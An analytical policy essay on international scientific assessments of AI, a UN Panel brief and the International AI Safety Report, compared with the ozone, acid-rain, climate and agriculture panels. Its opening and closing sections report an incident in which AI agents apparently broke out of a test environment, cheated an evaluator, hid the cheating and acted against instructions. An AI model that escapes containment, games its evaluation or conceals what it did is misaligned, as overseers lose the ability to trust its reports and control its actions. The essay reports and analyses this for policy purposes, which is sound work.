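
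The Panel had a good reason to choose this case, because both companies had disclosed details and outsiders had investigated. It also took poor security, the ordinary explanation, as its default reading. But a weak barrier can explain how an agent got out, not why it cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. If the critics are right that the incentives produced this behaviour, then the way companies train agents is part of the problem, which is close to the Panel's own conclusion.

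The critics make a stronger point about how the Panel selects topics. A panel that can write about any incident may pick the most dramatic one, and a co-chair who has warned about loss of control for years may find such cases especially interesting. The Panel has not published criteria for choosing topics, which makes its choice harder to defend.

The objection to humanlike language is the strongest of the four. The brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. That is reasonable, because describing an agent's actions without such words would be tiresome. But elsewhere, according to Tucker and colleagues, the brief describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group. "Willingly" is not shorthand for anything an observer can see. The Panel could have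 written that the agents' actions lowered their own expected reward and raised that of other agents, and given the evidence for both.

The brief also compares passages in the agents' reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a term from psychology for arguing towards a conclusion one already wants. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the input. They are right that it may not reveal why an agent acted, but they go too far in treating it as almost worthless. If an agent's written plan regularly matches what it does next, investigators can use the plan to predict its behaviour without assuming that the agent has a mind.

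One of the critics' examples is weak, because a statement about causes does not decide who is responsible. The example concerns a piece of software called Artifactory. The critics say that the sentence "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" shifts blame from the developers to the model. But an investigator can write that a spark caused a fire and still find the factory's owner negligent.

The critics argue that the Panel treats corporate misbehaviour as a technical problem and the company's legal responsibility as secondary, but the text only partly supports them. The disclaimer says that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Salvaggio had complained in July that the Panel's definition of AI left developers out, so this was an improvement. The brief also discusses civil liability as an established way to make those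 responsible bear some of the costs, and suggests that insurers could encourage safer behaviour. It then lists difficulties such as proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm.

Tucker and colleagues would prefer governments to act on liability without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. That is sensible, but the Panel is not allowed to recommend it. Liability might also do little in a case like this one. Courts mostly award compensation for damage, and 80,000 Hours wrote that the incidents so far had not caused significant damage. A company could have a serious near miss and face only a small claim. The Panel could usefully have said more about how well liability has worked in other industries, since that is a question of evidence.

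The critics also dislike how the brief presents extreme outcomes. It says that some experts consider human extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. The critics see this as false neutrality that helps to justify concern. The statement is accurate, but it would have been more helpful with a count of how many of the 40 members hold each view.

Their complaint about the Panel's opacity continues one that Tucker, Dignum and others made in July, when Tucker and colleagues argued that the *Preliminary Report* did not show how the Panel secured its independence. The press release for the brief again rules out UN review of the findings, but it leaves out who drafted the brief, who reviewed it and whether any member disagreed. Those details matter more than usual because Bengio's role at LawZero is a potential conflict of interest. The Panel does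 promise to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available, so readers will be able to see what changed.

### Living reviews, dashboards and standing teams

Living reviews, which are used in medicine, could be faster than occasional briefs. Their authors keep searching for new research and adding it, so readers always have a current version. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization kept a living guideline on drugs for the disease, so doctors did not have to wait years for a new edition. In November 2020 the guideline advised against remdesivir for hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trial results, it supported the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of hospitalization.

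Living reviews of drug trials worked partly because the questions stayed the same. Trial after trial measured whether a drug reduced deaths or hospital admissions, so new results were easy to compare with old ones. Few questions about AI stay the same in this way. One is whether the latest models help novices with laboratory work, if researchers repeat the same trial with each generation. Another is how much worse models perform in languages with little digital text than in English. A living review would suit those questions much better than broad ones, such as how AI will change democracy.

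A living review of AI, updated as new evidence appears, would have to go without a full outside review of each version and would often have to use preprints. Preprints can mislead reviews, as one did during the COVID-19 pandemic. In November 2020, a preprint from Egypt reported that the drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths from the disease, and several reviews included it. The website that hosted the preprint withdrew it in July 2021 after critics found serious problems in the data, and much of the apparent benefit disappeared when it was excluded. A living review of AI should therefore show how each conclusion would change if its most influential study turned out to be wrong. It would also need numbered versions, so that two governments quoting different figures could tell why they differed.

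A public dashboard is even quicker. Epoch AI, a research group, already publishes continuously updated charts of AI capabilities, and the UN Panel adapted several of them for its July report. The Panel could host a page of perhaps ten measures it considers reliable, so governments would not have to search for them.

A dashboard omits most of the experts' judgment. During the pandemic, a rise in recorded cases could mean more infections or just more testing, and the count alone did not show which. AI charts can mislead similarly. Scores on GPQA Diamond have flattened near 95%, which could look like a slowdown in AI when the test has become too easy. A dashboard also draws attention to whatever is easy to count, and most of the available counts come from rich countries and English-language tests. Each measure would need a short note on what it leaves out, and somebody would have to retire measures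 that no longer work.

The third possibility is a small standing team that must publish an update when certain events occur. The ozone panels have done something like this at governments' request. In May 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas whose production the treaty had ended, were rising again. That November the treaty's parties asked the panels for extra reports, well before the next full assessment.

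An AI panel could decide in advance which events require an update. One might be the first time a model passes a government institute's hardest test, and another might be an AI agent breaching systems outside the company that runs it. The first would have required an update after the UK institute's result in December. The second would have required one in July, and perhaps another when two more AI companies disclosed incidents of their own. A team of five or six people could manage two or three updates like these.

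A team of six cannot represent every region or discipline, and it would have little time to consult the rest of the Panel. It could also miss an important development that nobody had put on the list, so the Panel would still need the freedom to write about other things. To limit the damage from mistakes, the team could publish only the confirmed facts within two weeks, mark its interpretation as provisional, and invite outside comments before the full Panel endorsed a final version.

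Fixed triggers would also partly address the critics' complaint about the choice of case. If the Panel had published its list of triggers in June, nobody could have accused it in September of picking the incident that best suited its co-chair's views.

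## What made assessments in other fields change policy

Governments that act soon after an assessment may have been about to act anyway. Past assessments of ozone, acid rain, climate and agriculture differed widely in how much they influenced policy beyond the effects of commercial interests, public alarm and luck.

### Ozone: agreement before proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments argued about this for a decade. In 1984 American agencies, two UN bodies and European partners began a joint assessment, and about 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on the ozone treaty,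 calls it the most ambitious analysis of the stratosphere ever undertaken.

The assessors could not show that CFCs had already thinned the ozone layer. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no worldwide loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. British scientists reported a deep seasonal "hole" over Antarctica in 1985, but most researchers treated it as an anomaly because it did not fit the models.

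The joint assessment gave both sides the same data. According to Benedick, European governments had based their position largely on the claims of a few chemical companies. He was their opponent in the talks, but he recalls seeing an official European instruction typed on a chemical company's letterhead.

A much smaller exercise in April 1987 was probably more useful in the negotiations. The United States had presented results from a single model, and the other delegations had no way to check them. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) therefore asked modellers from Belgium, Norway, Britain and the United States to run the same policy options through their own models. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) gives the results. The models projected an ozone loss of 6.1% to 10.2% by 2050 if governments froze only the two main CFCs and a fifth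 of developed countries' use escaped the freeze. With a true global freeze on five chemicals, the projected loss was under 2%.

The choice of policy mattered more than the choice of model, so negotiators could concentrate on which chemicals to include. The modellers also said that their models treated the chemistry in similar ways, so they could all be wrong together. They advised governments to leave room in the treaty for a quick response to surprises.

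In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, in which they agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs. Six months later an international panel found that ozone had already thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Models had not predicted this thinning.

Governments could deal with this at the treaty's reviews, which took place every four years, and they had to convene expert panels at least a year before each one. According to UNEP's *Final Report*, the panels' chairs took questions from governments at one early meeting, and one chair showed how each control option would affect chlorine levels in the atmosphere.

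UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) lists the panels' findings alongside the decisions that followed. Between 1990 and 1992, the scientists identified the pesticide methyl bromide as a significant threat to ozone, and the technical experts found enough substitutes to end nearly all CFC use by 1995–1997. In 1992, governments added methyl bromide to the treaty and brought the phase-out dates forward. The panels' own leaders edited this account, so they had some reason to make the connection look close. But the decisions match the findings in detail, including the specific chemical added.

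### Why engineers helped to regulate their own companies

Other fields have copied the technical panel less than any other part of the response to ozone depletion. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, explains how the panel worked in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002).

Early assessments underestimated how far CFC use could be cut. In 1979 the RAND Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its use by at most 25%, whatever it was willing to pay, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50%. In the fifteen years after the Montreal Protocol, the use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by 95%. Both assessments had relied on industry for technical knowledge, and people who wanted deeper cuts did not know enough to prove the companies wrong.

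The panel that started work in 1988 also relied on industry, but under different conditions. Its organisers set up a separate group for each use, such as refrigeration, solvents or foam. Most members came from companies that used the chemicals. Until 1990, the organisers excluded the companies that made CFCs, because negotiators did not trust those companies after years of obstruction.

According to Parson, firms sent good engineers mainly because the treaty had already committed governments to a 50% cut. A company that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs needed a replacement soon, and a group of specialists from other firms could find one faster than its own staff. The process protected the firms from antitrust law while they worked together. The firms also learned where the market was heading. The engineers enjoyed working with the best people in their field.

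To keep self-interest from distorting the findings, the organisers chose members who understood one another's technology but wanted different things, and who could therefore spot one another's exaggerations. For example, a firm selling a substitute would gain from a fast transition, while a firm that had to buy the substitute would lose from a transition that was too fast.

The panel told governments how far and how quickly each use could fall, and left the decision to them. Its estimates were usually accurate or slightly cautious. Its members also went back to their industries and persuaded others to switch, so the panel helped bring about the reductions it was assessing. Later evaluations found that the phase-out went faster and cost less than negotiators had expected, according to GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*.

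Parson also describes when this failed. When firms believed they could block further controls, they did not take part seriously, and the reports were weak. When a finding could make or ruin a particular company, people kept what they knew to themselves.

Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, doubts that science drove the ozone treaty at all. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, and its manufacturers wanted their European rivals to face similar rules. Five firms in four countries dominated world CFC production. The clearest evidence of worldwide ozone loss came out after governments had signed.

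He is probably right about the years before 1987. American and European companies had access to the same science, but the Americans accepted international controls in 1986 while the Europeans kept resisting, and commercial interests explain that difference better than the assessment does. His argument is weaker for the years after the treaty, because rivalry between manufacturers does not explain why governments kept adding chemicals to the treaty and bringing deadlines forward just after the panels reported that this was feasible.

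### Acid rain: a model that both sides could use

Sulphur from one country's power stations can fall as acid rain on another country's lakes and forests. In 1985, 21 governments agreed to cut either their sulphur emissions or the amount that crossed their borders by at least 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they did so without an integrated computer model. All the parties complied, but the minimum percentage cut was the same for every country, regardless of where its sulphur fell or how much the soil there could absorb.

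For the next agreement, in 1994, negotiators used RAINS, a model built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. RAINS estimated each country's emissions from its energy use and pollution controls, then calculated where the wind would carry them. It compared the amount landing in each area with the area's critical load, which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly deposition at which long-term harm to ecosystems is unlikely. It also added up the cost of each country's controls. Negotiators could choose an environmental target and use the model to find the cheapest set of cuts that would meet it.

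An example with invented numbers shows why this helped. Suppose cutting a tonne of sulphur costs €500 in one country, and 40% of that country's sulphur lands on a group of damaged lakes. Keeping a tonne off the lakes costs €1,250. In a second country, cutting a tonne costs €300, but only 10% of its sulphur reaches the lakes, so keeping a tonne off them costs €3,000. The first country should make most of the cuts, even though each tonne costs more to cut there. Its government might reasonably ask why it should pay, but everyone would be arguing about the same figures.

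The 1994 agreement set a different target for each country and aimed to close at least 60% of the gap between actual deposition and critical loads. Governments still bargained, and Britain, for instance, got until 2010 to complete its 80% cut.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* states that negotiators could not have reached a later agreement on several pollutants without a model like RAINS. This is the institute's view of its own work, and it has overclaimed elsewhere. Its *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* credits the model with the original air pollution convention, which governments signed in 1979, before the institute built RAINS.

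Governments had agreed to a flat cut without a model and could have done so again, but they could hardly have agreed on dozens of unequal cuts without a trusted way to calculate what each would achieve. It also helped that IIASA had members from both sides of the Cold War. UNECE (2019), the UN body that hosts the convention, reports that work on the models increasingly brought Eastern and Western scientists together.

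### Climate: influence on goals, much less on emissions

The IPCC was set up with a treaty negotiation in mind. Its 1988 mandate, which Bommasani quotes, included "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". Benedick had recommended such a body a year earlier, modelled on the ozone assessments. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental rules supported the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups opposed it for the same reason.

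The IPCC published its first report in 1990. The UN opened negotiations on a climate convention that December, and governments adopted it in 1992. Public concern had been rising since the hot summer of 1988, so some agreement might have followed without the report. But governments had already accepted the IPCC's account of the science, so they did not have to begin by negotiating one. The convention's objective is to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it does not define "dangerous". The IPCC could not define the term for governments, because the definition depends on which losses people are willing to accept.

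For the 1.5°C goal, the policy came before the assessment. Small island states had campaigned for the goal for years, and governments wrote it into the 2015 Paris Agreement as something to pursue. They then asked the IPCC what it would involve. In its 2018 report, the IPCC projected that 70–90% of coral reefs would be lost with 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% with 2°C. It also found that staying near 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

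The assessors took a temperature goal that others had chosen and worked out a date that a finance ministry could plan for. A week after the report appeared, the British government asked its climate advisers to review the country's target. In June 2019 it wrote net zero by 2050 into law.

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by roughly two-thirds between 1990 and 2025, from about 23 billion tonnes a year to about 38 billion. They might have grown faster without the IPCC, though nobody can measure by how much. Its assessments helped produce three treaties, but they clearly did not have the effect on climate policy that the ozone panels had on CFCs.

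Grundmann thinks ozone policy and climate policy turned out differently because of the problems themselves. Governments could ban CFCs because other chemicals did the same job at low cost, whereas almost every part of the economy depended on fossil fuels. Countries also disagree about what would count as success on climate change.

Parson puts more of the blame on the IPCC's method. Its assessments of ways to cut emissions were organised around broad themes and written by large teams, mainly from universities, research institutes and governments, with very few engineers from industry. He proposed small technical groups for separate problems, such as steelmaking or household appliances, and thought even a low price on carbon might persuade companies to join. Such groups would probably have helped, but solar panels and batteries became cheap without them, so their absence cannot be the main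 reason emissions kept rising.

### An assessment that companies walked out of

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development had many of the features common to successful assessments. The World Bank and several UN agencies sponsored it, about 400 experts worked on it, and its director, Robert Watson, had led both ozone assessments and the IPCC. It appeared in 2008, during a world food crisis.

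Large biotechnology companies, including Syngenta, withdrew shortly before the end because they thought the draft was unfair to genetically modified crops. At the final meeting, 58 governments approved the summary, but the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully approve it. Supporters of small-scale farming have cited the report ever since, but it is hard to name a major government decision that depended on it.

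The companies' departure shows how little they had to lose, but it does not prove that the report was wrong about the crops. No treaty or regulation depended on the agricultural report, so a company that disliked the draft could reject it and carry on as before. In the ozone groups, a firm that walked out would still have faced the 50% cut, with less help in meeting it.

The subject was also too broad. The assessment had to cover how farming knowledge could reduce hunger and poverty, improve rural life and protect the environment worldwide. People who disagreed about the role of big companies in farming were bound to disagree about the conclusions, and no single ministry was responsible for acting on them.

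### A game about avoiding disaster

Whether better evidence makes countries more willing to cooperate depends partly on what the evidence is about, as Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in a laboratory experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

Students played a game in groups of ten. Each player had €20 in savings and 20 chips. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to give up, and the other ten cost €1 each. For every chip anyone gave, each player received €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips in total, every player lost €15 of their savings. Players could announce what they planned to give, but these announcements were not binding.

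The researchers then varied what the players knew:

| Version | Chips needed | Loss per player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything known** | 150 | €15 | Most groups avoided the loss |
| **Size of loss uncertain** | 150 | Between €10 and €20 | Most groups avoided the loss |
| **Threshold uncertain** | Between 100 and 200 | €15 | Cooperation collapsed |
| **Both uncertain** | Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | Cooperation collapsed |

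The payoffs explain these results. When the group needs exactly 150 chips, a fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. A player who expects the others to contribute their shares would save €1 by holding back one €1 chip, but lose more than €15. Nobody needs to enforce the agreement because, as Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the threat of catastrophe already does.

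If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who gives the chip, and every chip also pays 5 cents, so the player spends €1 to gain 20 cents. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would be better off if everyone gave, but each player is tempted to leave it to the others.

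Narrowing the uncertainty helps only if the range becomes very small. With these stakes, giving a €1 chip pays for itself when the range is less than about 16 chips wide, for example 143 to 157. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found that behaviour changes sharply at such a dividing line. Halving the uncertainty about a threshold would be a great scientific achievement, but it might therefore not change what governments do. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate can never come close enough to zero.

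Estimates of the damage can still matter. The experiment varied the loss only between €10 and €20, and even €10 is more than the €6 cost of a fair share. If the players had expected to lose more than €95 each, giving a €1 chip would have been worthwhile even with the widest range. Expectations about AI differ far more than the losses in the experiment did, with some people expecting a nuisance and others extinction. Evidence that settled that disagreement could change policy even if nobody ever found the threshold.

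*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know exactly where it is, than when there is none. Groups also cope better when some players signal early that they will pay and the burden is shared fairly.

Unlike students playing for a few euros, governments can punish one another and negotiate for decades. The ozone treaty is a counterexample to the game's result. Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, before the ozone suddenly collapsed. Nobody knew about that threshold until the world had crossed it, yet governments cooperated. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join that did not depend on the science. The technical panel also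 helped make the precautions cheaper. In the game, if the expensive chips had cost 15 cents instead of €1, a player who expected the others to give would have gained by giving too, despite the uncertainty.

### How much of this applies to AI

Nobody has found a threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. Researchers cannot say how capable a system would have to be for people to lose control of it, and proposed limits on computing power for training differ widely. An assessment that reports this uncertainty is unlikely to unite governments through fear of crossing a known threshold.

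Governments could still agree on a limit without a scientifically established threshold, as they did with the climate. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, as Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) note, but the IPCC had never identified 2°C as the threshold for danger. The limit was a political choice informed by science, and governments could measure their promises against it. An AI panel could help in the same way by showing what different limits would prevent and what burdens they would impose, provided that it did not present any of them as a natural threshold.

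Making precautions cheaper is a more promising aim, and the ozone engineers are the best model for it. As with CFCs, a few companies dominate AI production. An AI panel could start with security specialists and firms that use the technology, such as banks, hospitals and software companies, much as the ozone panel started with firms that used CFCs.

One suitable subject would be how to keep AI agents contained during tests. After the Hugging Face breach, every developer has reason to want better containment, and few compete for customers on how well they run a test environment. Training methods would be a poor subject because they are among the companies' most valuable secrets, and engineers would say as little as they could.

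Parson's most important condition is only partly met for AI. CFC users faced a specific cut by a set date, while most AI companies face general duties to assess and manage risk. The EU's demand for "state of the art" methods still gives them some reason to take part, since a respected panel could tell them what the phrase means in practice. Stricter rules would make companies more eager to join, but governments may want the panel's advice before they write the rules. The ozone negotiators faced the same problem and solved it by starting with a cut they knew they might have to revise.

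AI's military value makes cooperation harder than in any of the environmental cases. Eastern and Western scientists could share sulphur data during the Cold War because knowing where a rival's pollution landed gave neither side much advantage. A government may see its best AI models as a source of power and refuse to reveal what they can do. In the game's terms, a player who gives up a chip also falls behind a rival who keeps theirs. Technical groups would probably get further on problems that rivals share, such as criminals using AI to hack hospitals.

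The missing theory is a serious obstacle to building a RAINS for AI. RAINS uses physics and chemistry to calculate damage to soils from tonnes of sulphur emitted. Jackson and colleagues explain that the standard methods for estimating risk in nuclear power and aerospace assume engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for that, and methods for estimating cybersecurity risk assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable. A single model of AI's effects on society would give negotiators precise numbers with very little to support them.

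The ozone modellers of 1987 had unreliable models, as AI forecasters do now, and their method would suit AI well. A panel could give several forecasting teams the same four or five policies, such as independent testing before release or a delay before developers publish a model's weights. Each team would estimate how much every policy would change one harm, such as successful attacks on hospitals. If the estimates varied more between policies than between teams, governments would learn which policies mattered. If they varied more between teams, governments would learn not to rely on the estimates. The panel would also have to check whether the teams agreed only because they shared assumptions.

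AI's benefits and dangers are also harder to separate than those of CFCs. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, and a power station with a sulphur filter still produces electricity. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. Some precautions, such as stronger security around a company's unreleased models, leave most of the benefits intact. Others, such as not training a more capable model, give up the benefits along with the danger. An engineers' panel could do a lot to improve the first kind of precaution, but it could not make the loss of benefits from the second kind small.

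Early in the ozone talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Developing countries joined after they got about ten extra years to phase out most of the chemicals and a fund to pay their additional costs. A similar fund for AI would have to do more than pay for substitutes, since many of these countries have barely begun to use AI and would be giving up benefits they have not yet had. Before governments ask them to support any restriction, an assessment should estimate the gains in medical care, schooling and growth they would forgo, as carefully as it estimates the danger.

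## Whether governments accept and use the AI assessments

Estimates of what poorer countries could gain or lose from AI are useful only if governments accept the people who made them. Most governments accept the UN Panel, but the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, does not.

### The American objection

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution that created the Panel without a vote in August 2025, so no government had to put its position on record. Six months later, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members. The United States and Paraguay voted no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 117 countries voted yes, including Russia, China, and American allies in Europe and Asia. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Some may have wanted to avoid annoying the United States, and others may have been absent.

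Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes Lauren Lovelace of the US mission, who called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" because authoritarian regimes might influence them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the United States also wanted the UN to concentrate on its "core missions", such as peace and human rights.

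None of this disputes a scientific finding, since the Panel had not yet written anything. The objection is partly to the Panel governing AI, which it has no power to do. But its supporters have given the Americans some reason for suspicion. At the launch of the *Preliminary Report* in July, according to the United Nations transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" and warned of what would happen if AI advanced without shared rules. Co-chair Maria Ressa repeated that the Panel does not prescribe policy, and then said, "The prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where governments would meet for the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue cannot prescribe anything either, but an American official could reasonably have concluded from her remark that the science was the first stage of a process meant to end in rules.

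The American position has barely changed in a year. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In June 2026 the State Department offered an alternative it called "innovation sovereignty", which IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes as partnerships among free-market economies that each try to contribute to the next breakthroughs. In September 2026, Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* contrasted President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

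The United States seems to object to the forum more than to the science. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel. The US government also intervenes in AI at home. At the July launch, a reporter for Al Jazeera pointed out that it had withdrawn the models Mythos and Fable 5 and reinstated access only the night before. If the forum is the main objection, better evidence from the UN might not bring the United States into the process, though American officials could still read it.

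### What the Panel's supporters want

China voted for the members and asked them to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) as a "core issue". In June it told the Assembly that the world did not want an "AI Iron curtain" and called for more open sourcing of AI technology (full exchange in UN Transcripts). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

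China gives up little by offering this support, because Chinese companies already release many of the best open-weight models and China usually speaks alongside the Group of 77 at the UN. Its vote is therefore some evidence of where it wants governments to discuss AI, but almost no evidence about whether it would accept a finding that was awkward for Chinese companies.

European governments mostly ask about independence. In June the EU asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest when many members have ties to technology companies or AI laboratories, and how it settles scientific disagreements. On the day the members were appointed, Britain had urged them to agree on rules for writing reports and handling differences, and to publish them. Four months later it was still asking whether the Panel would publish its methodology. The Panel should take these requests seriously, because they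 come from governments that want it to succeed.

Developing countries welcomed the assessments most warmly. The Group of 77 and China (2026) said that impartial scientific guidance should help developing countries gain "technological autonomy" and design their own policies. At the June briefing, Uganda said that countries like it lack even the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. Morocco's representative said that, until now, governments have learned about AI from the companies that build it.

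They also want things that no scientific panel can supply. In June the Group of 77 asked the co-chairs about financing, technology transfer and intellectual property barriers. The Panel can measure the gap between countries with and without computing power, but it has no money to close it. Some of its strongest supporters may therefore be disappointed even if its science is excellent.

### Who backed each Safety Report

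Governments back the Safety Report by nominating someone to its advisory panel. The interim edition and the January 2025 edition each had nominees from 30 countries, including the United States and China. The 2026 edition had 29, because the United States dropped out while China stayed.

Calling a nomination "backing" overstates it, because nominees do not sign the text. A nomination shows that a government is willing to be associated with the work, but not that it agrees with the conclusions. The American absence left the writers with one fewer adviser and less standing in Washington, but it could not stop publication.

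### Citations and changed decisions

A government can mention an assessment without using it. A finding has changed a decision if officials knew of it beforehand, gave it as a reason, and would probably have chosen differently without it. Both AI reports have been mentioned often, but there is no clear public case yet of either one changing a decision.

An Australian government page summarises the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, names the Australian nominee and the Australian organisations that contributed, and links to the full text. This helps Australian officials find the report, but the page does not mention anything that Australia did as a result.

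The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first major event for both bodies. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) covers a session where Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute discussed the new Safety Report. At another session, Guterres introduced the UN Panel. Singapore promised to host a scientific meeting on AI safety in May, and speakers expected Southeast Asian countries to develop regional safety benchmarks. Nobody appears to have traced these commitments to a finding in either report.

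Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, gave a hypothetical example at the summit of how a finding could change a government's decision. If AI eliminates jobs, a government might consider a universal basic income, but if it mostly changes what people do in their jobs, training makes more sense. The evidence on jobs is still too weak for a government to know which outcome to prepare for.

Delegations were unlikely to make serious use of the *Preliminary Report* at the first Global Dialogue because it came out so shortly before. The Panel published it on a Wednesday and the Dialogue opened in Geneva the following Monday, so delegations had two full working days to read it and consult their ministries. South Korea had asked in June to see the report early for this reason. The organisers planned to involve Panel members in the thematic discussions, which would give governments a chance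 to question them. No government appears to have announced a decision that it attributed to the report.

By September, AI was a major subject at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier. On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The Panel had published its brief on the Hugging Face breach two days before, and Bengio addressed the Council about the same events.

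The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, still disagreed about whether global governance should follow. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Three days later, the two governments made a small deal to create a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Panel's brief had just given governments a reason to share incident reports, but both governments were probably reacting to the same breaches that prompted the brief. Leaders rarely improvise such agreements in three days, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to the November talks as the "next round",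 which suggests that the two sides had already begun talks. The published accounts of the deal mention neither assessment.

Laws offer slightly better evidence, though only for the Safety Report. The EU reached political agreement on its AI Act in December 2023, before either body had published anything. California's SB 53 came later, in September 2025. Its opening findings refer to an expert group convened by the governor, and that group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Safety Report, so there is a traceable link from the international assessment to the law. But the bill's sponsor had already got a stricter bill through the legislature in 2024, before the first full edition of the Safety Report, and the governor had vetoed it. The assessment may have made the second bill easier to defend, but California would probably have passed something similar without it.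 No law or national strategy appears to be based on a finding by the UN Panel, which is unsurprising after five months.

### Do shared facts settle anything?

At the India summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that people often disagree about solutions because they lack a common understanding of the problem (Digital Watch, *Why science metters in global AI governance*, 2026). If he is right, a good assessment should bring governments closer to agreement.

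Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, thinks that trying to settle the facts before debating values is often backwards. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argues that the world is so complicated that different disciplines can produce different but sound accounts of the same problem. People with conflicting values then choose the account that suits them, and more research gives them more to choose from. He recommends arguing openly about values first, then using science to pursue whatever goal people have agreed on.

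In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke argues that the role of experts should depend on whether people want the same thing. People who hear that a tornado is coming all want to survive, so a fact about its path settles whether they should go to the basement. People arguing about abortion want different things, so a fact like that won't settle the dispute. In such disputes, Pielke wants experts to set out a wider range of options and explain what each would do. Experts who present one option as what the science requires are campaigning for it, even if they don't admit it.

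The usual reply to both is that facts can show that a claim is false even when they cannot determine which policy is best. Two ministers may reasonably disagree about how much to spend on flood defences, but neither can credibly deny that the river floods once the evidence shows that it does.

The dispute over what to do about AI agents after the Hugging Face breach is a fair test of whether governments accept and use the assessments. Before July, a government could dismiss warnings about agents acting against instructions as laboratory curiosities. Bengio acknowledged to the Security Council that many people suspected the companies of a marketing stunt. That suspicion became very hard to maintain after OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible and outside researchers investigated. The evidence also limits what the most worried people can claim, because one breach that people detected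 and stopped does not show that humans will lose control of AI.

Within those limits, Sarewitz's account fits well. Security engineers look at the breach and see weak barriers, so they want better containment. Researchers who study how models acquire their aims see a fault in training, and some of them want regulators to approve models in advance. Tucker and colleagues, the Panel's critics, see companies cutting corners and want them held legally liable. All these diagnoses are consistent with what happened, and several could be right at once. More detail about the breach might only help each group strengthen its case. The American and Chinese representatives also heard the same briefing together and remained on opposite sides.

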